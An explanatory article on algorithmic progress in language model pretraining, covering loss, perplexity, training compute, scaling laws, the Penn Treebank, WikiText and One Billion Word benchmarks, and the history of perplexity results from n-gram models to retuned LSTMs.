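# Algorithmic progress in language model pretraining

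## What is measured: loss, compute and the saving at equal performance

Algorithmic progress in language model pretraining is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of predictive accuracy. Better model designs, better training procedures and better-chosen training text all contribute to it. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

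### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model predicts, which may be a word, part of a word or a character. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. During training, the model goes through a large body of text. The training procedure compares its prediction at each token with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The number of training tokens is the number of tokens the model goes through in this way.

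This stage is pretraining, the first and usually the largest. Post-training comes afterwards and includes further training on worked answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the shorthand that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, so their eight-month figure is not a rate for AI progress as a whole. It excludes gains from techniques that developers apply to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and found that most raised scores on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute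 would have.

### Loss and perplexity

Researchers score next-token prediction by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The cat drank milk", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave the four words these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given | Negative natural logarithm |
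|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| drank | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| milk | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here *e*^2.30, or 10. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "milk" a probability of 0.50 and left the other three unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

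Machine learning papers usually call the loss "cross-entropy", and the charts that OpenAI published in November 2026 call it "log-perplexity". Researchers normally compute it on text kept out of the training data, because a model can score well on a passage it has memorised. The result also depends on which text they choose and how they split it into tokens, so a loss is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

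Raschka points out that loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it succeeds at tasks, but finds it "fascinating" how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. Loss is useful for a historical study because researchers were reporting perplexity long before language models could answer exam questions.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns against confusing it with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can carry out per second.

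A simple rule gives the approximate total: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4. GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about

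6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule omits some smaller parts of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model can see at once. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10^23, so the rule's estimate is about an eighth too low. This error is small compared with the differences discussed here, which reach factors of hundreds or thousands.

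Loss falls predictably as compute increases. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed smooth power laws across more than six orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. In their fit, ten times the compute cut the loss by only about 11%.

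The loss cannot fall to zero. Several words could reasonably follow "The cat drank", and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular writer chose. The part of the loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the irreducible part its own term in their formula and identified it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1.9 for its own experiments, which would mean that no model could get below a perplexity of about 6.7 on that text.

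### Reading the saving off two curves

A new, better training method has its own curve of loss against compute, below and to the left of the old method's. The numbers in this sketch are invented. "o" marks the old method, "n" marks the new one, and each step along the bottom is a tenfold increase in compute.

```
loss
3.6 |     o
3.5 |         o
3.4 |             o
3.3 |                 o
3.2 |     n---------------o
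3.1 |         n           |   o
3.0 |             n   n   |       o   o
2.9 |                     n               o
2.8 |                         n   n
2.7 |                                 n   n
    +-----+---------------+---------------+----
        10^20           10^21           10^22
                training compute (FLOP)
```

The horizontal line joins two models with the same loss, 3.2. The old method needed 10^21 FLOP to reach that loss and the new one needed 10^20, a tenfold saving. The vertical line joins two models trained with the same compute, 10^21 FLOP. At that compute, the new method lowers the loss from 3.2 to 2.9.

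Algorithmic progress is the horizontal gap between the curves. Ho and colleagues define it the same way, calling one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The vertical gap is a worse measure because it shrinks as both curves approach the irreducible loss. In the sketch, the compute saving is tenfold everywhere, but the reduction in loss falls from 0.4 at 10^20 FLOP to a little over 0.2 at 10^22.

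Chinchilla is a real example of the vertical gap. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute budget as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. It predicted text and performed tasks better than Gopher, entirely because they divided the budget differently between parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues converted this improvement into a horizontal gap and got a two- to fourfold saving in compute for the largest models of the time.

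Davidson and colleagues call this kind of saving the compute-equivalent gain. To measure it, they propose training one model with the old method and another with the new, each with compute *C*, then estimating *C′*, the compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. The gain is *C′*/*C*. In the sketch, with *C* at 10^21, the new method reaches a loss of 2.9, which the old method reaches only at 10^22, so the gain is 10. This calculation assumes that every run makes the best use of its compute, since a badly tuned old model would make the gain look larger than it is.

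The measured saving also depends on what can be changed in the old method. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design that reuses computation from the previous token. At a fixed model size, an ordinary model needed 1.10 times as much compute to reach the same loss, even after accounting for the new design's extra passes through the training data. But the ordinary model did about as well when that extra compute was used to make it larger.

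The curves in the sketch are parallel on this logarithmic scale, so a single number describes the gain. In general the curves need not be parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with *C*. If *f* changes with *C*, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a figure for its gain is incomplete without the amount of compute.

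Effective compute is the physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year, so it expresses the saving as a larger compute budget. A run of 10^23 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. The doubling time of effective compute from better methods equals the halving time of the compute needed for a fixed result, and authors use the two terms interchangeably.

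The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the measured gains can also come from better data. If a developer filters out junk text and the model learns the same amount from fewer tokens, the curve moves left just as it would for a better architecture. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate the two causes. Epoch AI, the research organisation where much of this work began, prefers the term "software progress" for that reason in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

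### What the saving leaves out

Developers have also been using far more compute, which moves a model down an existing curve without shifting the curve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. An eight-month halving time for the compute needed to reach equal performance is equivalent to about 2.8-fold growth a year. New methods and more compute both lower the loss of the newest models, and developers usually adopt them together, so falling losses alone do not show how much each contributed.

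Better chips perform more operations per second or per dollar, so the same training run finishes sooner or costs less, but they don't reduce the number of operations in the run. Epoch AI compares the eight-month halving time for required compute with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computing hardware. Developers benefit from both trends, so the price of reaching a given loss falls faster than either alone would suggest.

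The price of using a finished model can fall even when training it takes more compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained in Chinchilla's proportions and expects users to run 10^13 tokens through it. The developer minimizes total compute, for training and use together, by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text as the larger model would need. This cuts the total by 28%, but the training run itself takes about 29% more compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. A fall in what companies charge per token may reflect choices like this one, so it is weak evidence about the efficiency of pretraining.

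### Why the rate matters

The rate of algorithmic progress affects how fast AI would improve if training budgets stopped growing. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer who uses the same amount of training compute every year can, after two years, match what would originally have taken eight times as much. Slower growth in spending or a shortage of chips would then slow progress without stopping it. Fast algorithmic progress also helps smaller developers achieve results that only the largest can afford today, provided the better methods spread.

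It also affects laws that set a limit in compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring it into the category of models with systemic risk. If compute requirements halve every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years later using about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the limit. The saving over two years would be about threefold at one end of the confidence interval, where the limit would need occasional adjustment, and about 28-fold at the other, where it would become largely ineffective within a few years.

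This arithmetic assumes that equal loss means roughly equal capability, and that the savings hold for models as large as those the law targets. Even with these savings, the largest new models would stay above the threshold as long as their compute keeps growing. The models that fall below it are later ones with the same abilities as those it originally covered. The Act allows for this by requiring the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

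## The test sets: Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word

To compare a model from 2012 with one from 2023, a researcher needs the loss of both on the same text. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) observed in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that perplexity can exceed 1,000 on a difficult task with little training data and a large vocabulary, and is often below 100 on an easy one. Collecting published scores on a test that researchers used for years is far easier than retraining every old model and testing it on new text, which would require rebuilding hundreds of systems, some of them from papers that omit even the number of parameters.

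Older papers often use three such tests: Penn Treebank (PTB), WikiText-103 (WT103) and the One Billion Word Benchmark (1BW). Each comes with its own training text. Before 2019, researchers usually trained a model on that text and tested it on a held-out part of the same collection.

For their eight-month estimate, Ho and colleagues used PTB, WT103 and WikiText-2, a smaller version of WT103, because researchers had evaluated models on these sets for many years. They did not use 1BW. The WikiText sets were released only in 2016, so the data for the first years of the trend come from PTB.

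### How researchers built them

PTB began as a resource for linguists. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes more than 4.5 million words of American English, which the project labelled with parts of speech between 1989 and 1992. Language modelling researchers later divided the *Wall Street Journal* part by section, using 0–20 for training, 21–22 for tuning and 23–24 for testing. Many research groups used exactly this division and the same vocabulary, which Mikolov and colleagues called "quite rare" in the field.

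The standard version of PTB is newspaper text in lower case, with almost no punctuation and with "N" in place of every number. A single marker for unknown words replaces every word outside the 10,000 most frequent. For example, "The company sold 4,000 tons in March, Zabriskie said" would become "the company sold N tons in march (unknown) said". The model then has to predict only "(unknown)", which is much easier than predicting "Zabriskie".

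*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText to address these limitations. Its text comes from the 28,595 Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". It leaves out sections that consisted mainly of lists but keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and its vocabulary includes every word that occurs at least three times. WT103 uses 60 whole articles for tuning, another 60 for testing and the rest for training. WikiText-2 has the same 120 held-out articles but only 600 training articles, which makes it about twice the size of PTB.

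1BW is older than WikiText and much larger. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, started from 2.9 billion words of news text prepared for a 2011 machine translation workshop. Removing duplicate sentences left 829 million words, which the name rounds up to one billion. They shuffled the sentences, held out 1% of them and used a fiftieth of the held-out sentences as the test set.

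The table's figures for PTB and WikiText come from Merity and colleagues, and those for 1BW from Chelba and colleagues. The training count for 1BW covers 99% of the text that remained after they removed duplicates.

| | PTB | WikiText-2 | WT103 | 1BW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Wall Street Journal* | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Online news |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 | about 821 million |
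| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 | 159,658 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 | 793,471 |
| Rule for keeping a word | 10,000 most frequent | 3 or more occurrences | 3 or more occurrences | 3 or more occurrences |
| Unknown-word markers | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.28% |
| Capitals and punctuation | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Order of the text | Running text | Whole articles | Whole articles | Shuffled sentences |

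Even these counts depend on what is treated as a token. Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* lists only 887,521 training tokens for PTB, probably because it excludes end-of-line markers.

### What a good score depends on

The main difficulty with PTB is its small training set. One of the model sizes in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) has 24 million parameters, or about 26 for every token in that set, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than one per training token. A model with many parameters per token can memorise its training text and then do badly on new text, which is called overfitting. Regularization methods limit overfitting. A common one is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that its predictions don't depend too heavily on any of them.

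*Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) describes preventing overfitting as "a major focus of research" on PTB and notes that almost all competitive models used some form of dropout. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) set records on both PTB and WikiText-2. It used the LSTM, a 1997 network design that reads text one token at a time, but regularized it better and changed the training procedure.

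Gains of this kind may not carry over to models with plenty of text. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) warned that many ideas work well on small datasets but bring no improvement on larger ones. The reverse also happens. Among models trained on PTB's own text, *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) lists a regularized LSTM with a perplexity of 52.4 and Transformer-XL, a version of the transformer, with 55.4. The transformer is the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, yet it shows no advantage on this test, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to measure progress in pretraining.

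WikiText-2 is small enough to have the same problem. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* found that models tuned for PTB did reasonably well on WikiText-2. One exception was a network design that an automated search selected for its PTB score. It almost matched the best models on PTB but fell behind on WikiText-2, which suggested the design itself might have overfitted to PTB.

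WT103 has about fifty times as much training text as WikiText-2. Its articles average about 3,600 tokens, so a model that can use text from several paragraphs back has an advantage. A person's name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again, even if it is very rare in English. Merity and colleagues let an LSTM copy any of the previous 100 words and found that this helped most with rare words. In one PTB passage, the model predicted the surname "Rosenthal", which occurs only three times in the training text, by copying it from 65 words earlier. WT103 offers many more chances to do this than PTB because its vocabulary keeps most rare names.

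1BW offers almost no useful context beyond the current sentence, since the preceding sentence comes from an unrelated article. Chelba and colleagues warned that the benchmark is not useful for testing models that use context across sentences. Models do better on it if they have the capacity to learn from a very large and varied collection of single sentences. When Jozefowicz and colleagues widened one layer of an LSTM from 512 to 2,048 units, perplexity fell from 54.1 to 43.7, and their best models were the largest that fitted in GPU memory. Regularization still mattered, as dropout lowered the perplexity of one of their large models from 37.9 to 32.2.

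### From the benchmark's text to the web

GPT-2 changed how researchers used these tests. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then tested it on the older benchmarks without training it on the benchmarks' own text, which is called zero-shot testing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported a zero-shot score for GPT-3, but only on PTB. The table shows the perplexities, along with the earlier records listed in the GPT-2 paper.

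| Test set | Earlier record | GPT-2, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | 46.54 | 35.76 | 20.50 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 18.34 | Not reported |
| WT103 | 18.3 | 17.48 | Not reported |
| 1BW | 21.8 | 42.16 | Not reported |

GPT-2 gained most on PTB and WikiText-2, the two benchmarks with little training text of their own. The two WikiText rows use the same test articles, but the earlier records differ by a factor of two, probably in large part because the WikiText-2 model had 2 million training tokens and the WikiText-103 model had 103 million. GPT-2 trained on neither set, and its two scores are almost equal. On 1BW it did much worse than the earlier record. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the size of 1BW's training set and to the shuffling, which removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 had learned to use.

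After this change, the test measured something slightly different. An LSTM from 2017 was trained on *Wall Street Journal* text in exactly the format of the test, whereas GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages and then tested on text with missing capitals, stray spaces and a marker for unknown words that occurred only 26 times in its 40 GB of training text. Radford and colleagues reversed some of this formatting before testing, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

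The formula Ho and colleagues fitted includes the amount of training text, so it can allow for GPT-2 having trained on more. It has no term for how closely that text resembles the test. They argue that this effect is minor because most of their models had trained on a larger collection than the benchmark's own. That is open to doubt, because 127 of the 230 models in their analysis of the transformer used other designs, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and researchers typically trained those on the benchmark's text.

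### Test text in the training data

Developers who collect text from the whole web can easily include a test set by accident, and the model's score then partly reflects memorization. This is especially likely with WikiText because most large collections contain Wikipedia.

Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from WebText for this reason. They also measured what share of the eight-word sequences in each test set appeared in the training data. For WT103, the overlap was 2.4% with WebText but 9.1% with WT103's own training set, which also contained one of the 60 test articles. For 1BW, it was 3.8% with WebText and 13.2% with 1BW's own training set. Some of these matches are just common phrases, but the benchmarks had some overlap between their own training and test sets before anyone trained on the web, so older scores are not a perfectly clean baseline.

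*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) omits the Wikipedia tests from its evaluation of GPT-3 because the training data contained them entirely, and omits 1BW because the data contained a large part of it. PTB did not have this problem because it is older than the modern internet.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model based on the design of GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, while keeping the total amount of text constant, reduced the model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a fall of about a third. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data lowered perplexity as much as three to four years of progress would.

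Some of that fall is legitimate. A model trained on other Wikipedia articles learns the style and subject matter of an encyclopedia, and the eight-month figure is supposed to include gains from better text. The experiment cannot separate this learning from memory of the test articles. In the historical trend, Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect only a few models, such as GPT-2, which came after developers moved to web text but before they routinely included Wikipedia. Those models look worse than they should, so progress in the years just after them looks faster than it was.

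### Outdated text and fewer published scores

*No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) found that scores on 1BW get worse as the training data becomes more recent, because the news sentences in the test set refer to events and people of 2011 and earlier. A newer model can therefore score worse without being a worse model. PTB is even older, but GPT-3's result on it suggests that age alone does not prevent a large improvement.

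Developers gradually stopped reporting these scores routinely. The leading entries on OpenCodePapers' *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank* leaderboard date from 2017 to May 2020, though the leaderboard may not have been updated since. Ho and colleagues had to run the tests themselves for 25 of the models in their dataset. Some researchers continued to report scores. In December 2023, *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* combined models to lower perplexity on PTB and WikiText-2.

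A developer can instead hold out some of its own text. In 2019, Radford and colleagues tuned GPT-2 using a held-out 5% sample of WebText. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss curves computed on private held-out code. Keeping a test private makes leakage much less likely, but outsiders cannot run older or rival models on it, so they cannot link its results to earlier PTB and WikiText scores.

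## Perplexity before the transformer: from word counts to LSTMs

Researchers were publishing perplexity scores long before the transformer appeared in 2017, and the scores fell for most of that period. New designs, larger models, longer training and better-chosen settings all lowered them, but papers of the period rarely separated these causes.

### Counting short word sequences

For a long time, the standard language model was a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. A trigram model (*n* = 3) estimates the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" by dividing the count of "party on Tuesday" in the training text by the count of "party on". *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) uses this example to show the weakness of raw counts. If "party on" occurs 20 times but never before "Tuesday",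 the estimate is zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole test text infinite.

Smoothing methods take a little probability from sequences that occurred and give it to sequences that did not. Kneser-Ney smoothing worked best in every situation Goodman examined. For a bigram model, which uses only one preceding word *v* to predict the next word *w*, the formula is

P(*w* | *v*) = (C(*vw*) − D) / C(*v*) + λ(*v*) × N(*w*) / N

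Here C(*v*) is the number of times *v* occurs and C(*vw*) is the number of times the pair occurs. D is a fixed discount, N(*w*) is the number of different words that occur before *w*, and N is the number of different word pairs in the text. The first term is zero if the pair never occurs. λ(*v*) is set so that the second term adds back exactly the probability that the discount removed.

Take an invented text of 10,000 words with 5,000 different pairs, and let D be 0.75. The word "on" occurs 20 times, followed by 8 different words. The discount removes 8 × 0.75 = 6 of the 20 counts, so λ is 6/20, or 0.3. If "on Monday" occurs 5 times, the first term gives it 4.25/20 = 0.21 instead of the raw 0.25. Neither "on Tuesday" nor "on Francisco" occurs, so both depend on the second term:

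| | Tuesday | Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the text | 10 | 50 |
| Different words before it | 8 | 1 ("San") |
| Estimate from occurrences | 0.3 × 10/10,000 = 0.0003 | 0.3 × 50/10,000 = 0.0015 |
| Kneser-Ney estimate | 0.3 × 8/5,000 = 0.00048 | 0.3 × 1/5,000 = 0.00006 |

Kneser-Ney makes "on Francisco" one-eighth as likely as "on Tuesday", because "Francisco" is common but follows only "San". A method that relied on how often each word occurs would make "on Francisco" five times as likely as "on Tuesday".

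Goodman combined this smoothing with several other refinements. Five-word sequences replaced three-word ones. A cache raised the probability of recently used words, clustering pooled the counts of similar words such as weekdays, and skipping ignored one of the preceding words. Separate models covered different kinds of sentence, such as market reports and general news. Compared with a trigram model that used an older smoothing method, the combination cut perplexity by 50% with 100,000 words of training text and by 41% with 284 million. These are reductions in loss of 0.69 and 0.53, so the refinements helped less with more text. By Goodman's very rough estimate, the full model was 32 times the size of a standard trigram model.

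Goodman harshly criticized the field's habit of comparing new models with a plain trigram instead of a well-smoothed 5-gram or a trigram with a cache, arguing that a weak baseline makes it easy "to give the illusion of progress".

### Neural networks and recurrence

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the counts with a neural network. The network represents each word as a vector of 30 to 100 numbers learned in training. It joins the vectors of the last few words, passes them through a layer of simple units and produces the probability that each word in the vocabulary comes next. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raises the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room, even if the two sentences share few words.

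On the Brown corpus, a varied collection of about 1.2 million words of English, their network had a perplexity of 276 alone and 252 when they averaged its predictions with those of a trigram model. The best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312. The gap was smaller on Associated Press news, with 14 million words of training text, where the combination had a perplexity of 109 and the best n-gram model had 117.

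Goodman had already tested an earlier version of this network on its developers' data. The developers had reported a perplexity about 25% below that of a trigram model with simple smoothing. Goodman built a stronger n-gram model, with Kneser-Ney smoothing, word clusters and four preceding words of context, which reached a perplexity of 254.6, against 258 for the network. Goodman still judged the network's result very good, because its developers had combined it with a weak trigram model and could expect a further gain from a better one.

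Bengio's network takes a fixed number of preceding words as input. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, removed this limit by feeding the hidden layer's output at each word back in as part of the input for the next word. In principle, information from any earlier word can then reach the current prediction. With 6.4 million words of newspaper training text, their best single network had a perplexity of 171, compared with 221 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram. Averaging three networks lowered the perplexity to 151.

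The same three networks reached 128 when they kept training during the test, a technique later called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts a stretch of text, then adjusts its parameters to that text before moving on, so a new name becomes more likely once it has appeared. The model never trains on a word before predicting it. But the score is for a model that keeps learning from the test text, and it is lower than the same model would get with fixed parameters.

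### LSTMs and dropout

A simple recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden layer at every word, so information from early words tends to fade. An LSTM adds memory cells. At each word it updates the value *c* in every cell by

*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*

where *g* is a candidate value computed from the current word and the previous output. The gates *f* and *i* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same inputs. With *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged, for hundreds of words if necessary. With *f* = 0 and *i* = 1, the new value replaces the old one. A third gate sets how much of the cell's content goes into the output.

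The gain on PTB does not seem to come mainly from very long memory. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) restricted an LSTM to the previous eight words and found that it matched an LSTM with access to the whole sentence so far. The restricted LSTM's perplexity was 34% below that of a Kneser-Ney model. Text from earlier sentences helped somewhat, since clearing the memory at the start of each sentence raised an ordinary LSTM's perplexity from 84 to 95.

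Overfitting limited the size of LSTMs on PTB. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) found that their best two-layer LSTM without dropout had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted. It scored a perplexity of 114.5. Ordinary dropout had not worked well on recurrent networks, since it disturbs the memory at every word. Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections that run upwards through the layers, not to those that carry information from one word to the next. In a two-layer LSTM, information passes through dropout three times, however many words back it comes from. This let them train a model with 1,500 units per layer, which scored 78.4. Averaging 38 such models lowered the perplexity to 68.7.

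Later work refined the regularization. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) reached 73.4 with variational dropout, which switches off the same units throughout a sequence. That score required averaging the model's predictions over many random dropout patterns, which takes far more computation at test time. AWD-LSTM, a record-setting LSTM from 2017, drops individual connections between one word's state and the next, and averages the parameters over many training steps. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, by Gábor Melis and colleagues, lists AWD-LSTM's scores as 57.3 on PTB and 65.8 on WikiText-2.

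Two other techniques used in 2017 lowered perplexity but required more computation. Language models normally use a softmax function to turn the network's output into probabilities that add up to 1. A mixture of softmaxes computes several sets of probabilities and averages them with weights that depend on the context. This allows a wider range of predictions but multiplies the work in the output layer. The second technique was a return to dynamic evaluation. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) applied it to a standard LSTM and to AWD-LSTM, and improved the records on PTB and WikiText-2.

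### Larger models on One Billion Word

1BW had nearly a thousand times as much training text as PTB, so it was better suited to large models. Chelba and colleagues' baseline, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, had a perplexity of 67.6, and a combination of techniques cut that by 35%. By 2016 the best published single-model perplexity was 51.3, from a recurrent network with 20 billion parameters that also took n-gram features as input.

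Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered the record perplexity to 30.0 with an LSTM of about 1 billion parameters. The model built each word's input vector from the word's letters instead of storing a separate vector for every word. Averaging ten LSTMs with an n-gram model gave 23.7. They trained on 32 GPUs, and one of their smaller LSTMs beat the old record after two hours. The best single model took about 5 days to reach 35, 10 days to reach 32.5 and 3 weeks to reach its final score. Each doubling of training time therefore lowered its perplexity by about 7 or 8%, with no change in method. This is slightly less than the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress.

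The tables list the main scores, with single models first. "News" is the newspaper text that Mikolov and colleagues used in 2010. Scores on different test sets are not comparable.

| Year | Single model | Test set | Perplexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Neural network, four preceding words | Brown | 276 | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2010 | Recurrent network | News | 171 | Mikolov and colleagues |
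| 2013 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1BW | 67.6 | Chelba and colleagues |
| 2014 | LSTM without dropout | PTB | 114.5 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2014 | Large LSTM with dropout | PTB | 78.4 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2015 | LSTM with variational dropout, averaged over dropout patterns | PTB | 73.4 | *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* |
| 2016 | Large LSTM with letter-based input | 1BW | 30.0 | Jozefowicz and colleagues |
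| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | PTB | 57.3 | Listed by Melis and colleagues |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | WikiText-2 | 65.8 | Listed by Melis and colleagues |

| Year | Combination | Test set | Perplexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Neural network and trigram | Brown | 252 | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2003 | Neural network and trigram | AP News | 109 | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2010 | Three recurrent networks | News | 151 | Mikolov and colleagues |
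| 2010 | The same, with dynamic evaluation | News | 128 | Mikolov and colleagues |
| 2014 | 38 large LSTMs with dropout | PTB | 68.7 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2016 | Ten LSTMs and an n-gram model | 1BW | 23.7 | Jozefowicz and colleagues |

### Retuning the old designs

By 2017 several newer recurrent designs had published better scores on PTB than the LSTM. Melis and colleagues suspected that uneven tuning of hyperparameters explained some of the difference. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters) and the strength of dropout. If a team tries many settings for its new design but copies the old design's settings from an earlier paper, the new design will tend to score better.

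They compared the LSTM with two other architectures. The recurrent highway network (RHN) performs several processing steps for each word. The other, which they call NAS, came from an automated search over thousands of candidate designs. They gave all three the same parameter budgets and used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate, several kinds of dropout, the penalty on large parameters and the division of parameters between word vectors and the rest of the network. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

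The table shows their test perplexities. The earlier scores are from models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | PTB, earlier score | PTB, retuned, 10 million parameters | PTB, retuned, 24 million | WikiText-2, retuned, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. With only 10 million parameters it beat the earlier scores of both rivals.

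They also retrained their best models from different random starting points to check how much of this could be luck. Perplexity varied by about 0.4 on PTB and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Much of that variation appeared even with an identical starting point, because the order of operations on a GPU is not fixed. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 is a robust difference between models trained in this way. The LSTM's lead over the RHN is well above 1.0, while AWD-LSTM's lead over the retuned LSTM on PTB (57.3 against 58.3) is 1.0.

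The clearest evidence that tuning lowers perplexity comes from WikiText-2. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 76.3 with settings chosen for PTB and 65.9 with settings chosen for WikiText-2. The architecture, parameter budget and training text were the same in both cases.

On PTB, perplexity fell from 78.4 with the 2014 LSTM to 58.3 with the retuned one, a drop of 0.30 in the loss, but several things changed at once. A 2016 LSTM that scored 69.0 already used variational dropout and shared a single set of word vectors between input and output. Removing either from the retuned model raised its perplexity by 5 or 6 points. Together they can account for the first 0.13 of the drop. The remaining 0.17, more than half, came mostly from better settings, along with some smaller changes to the network and the training procedure. Little of it came from added depth, since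 a retuned LSTM with two layers, like the 2016 one, still reached 59.6.

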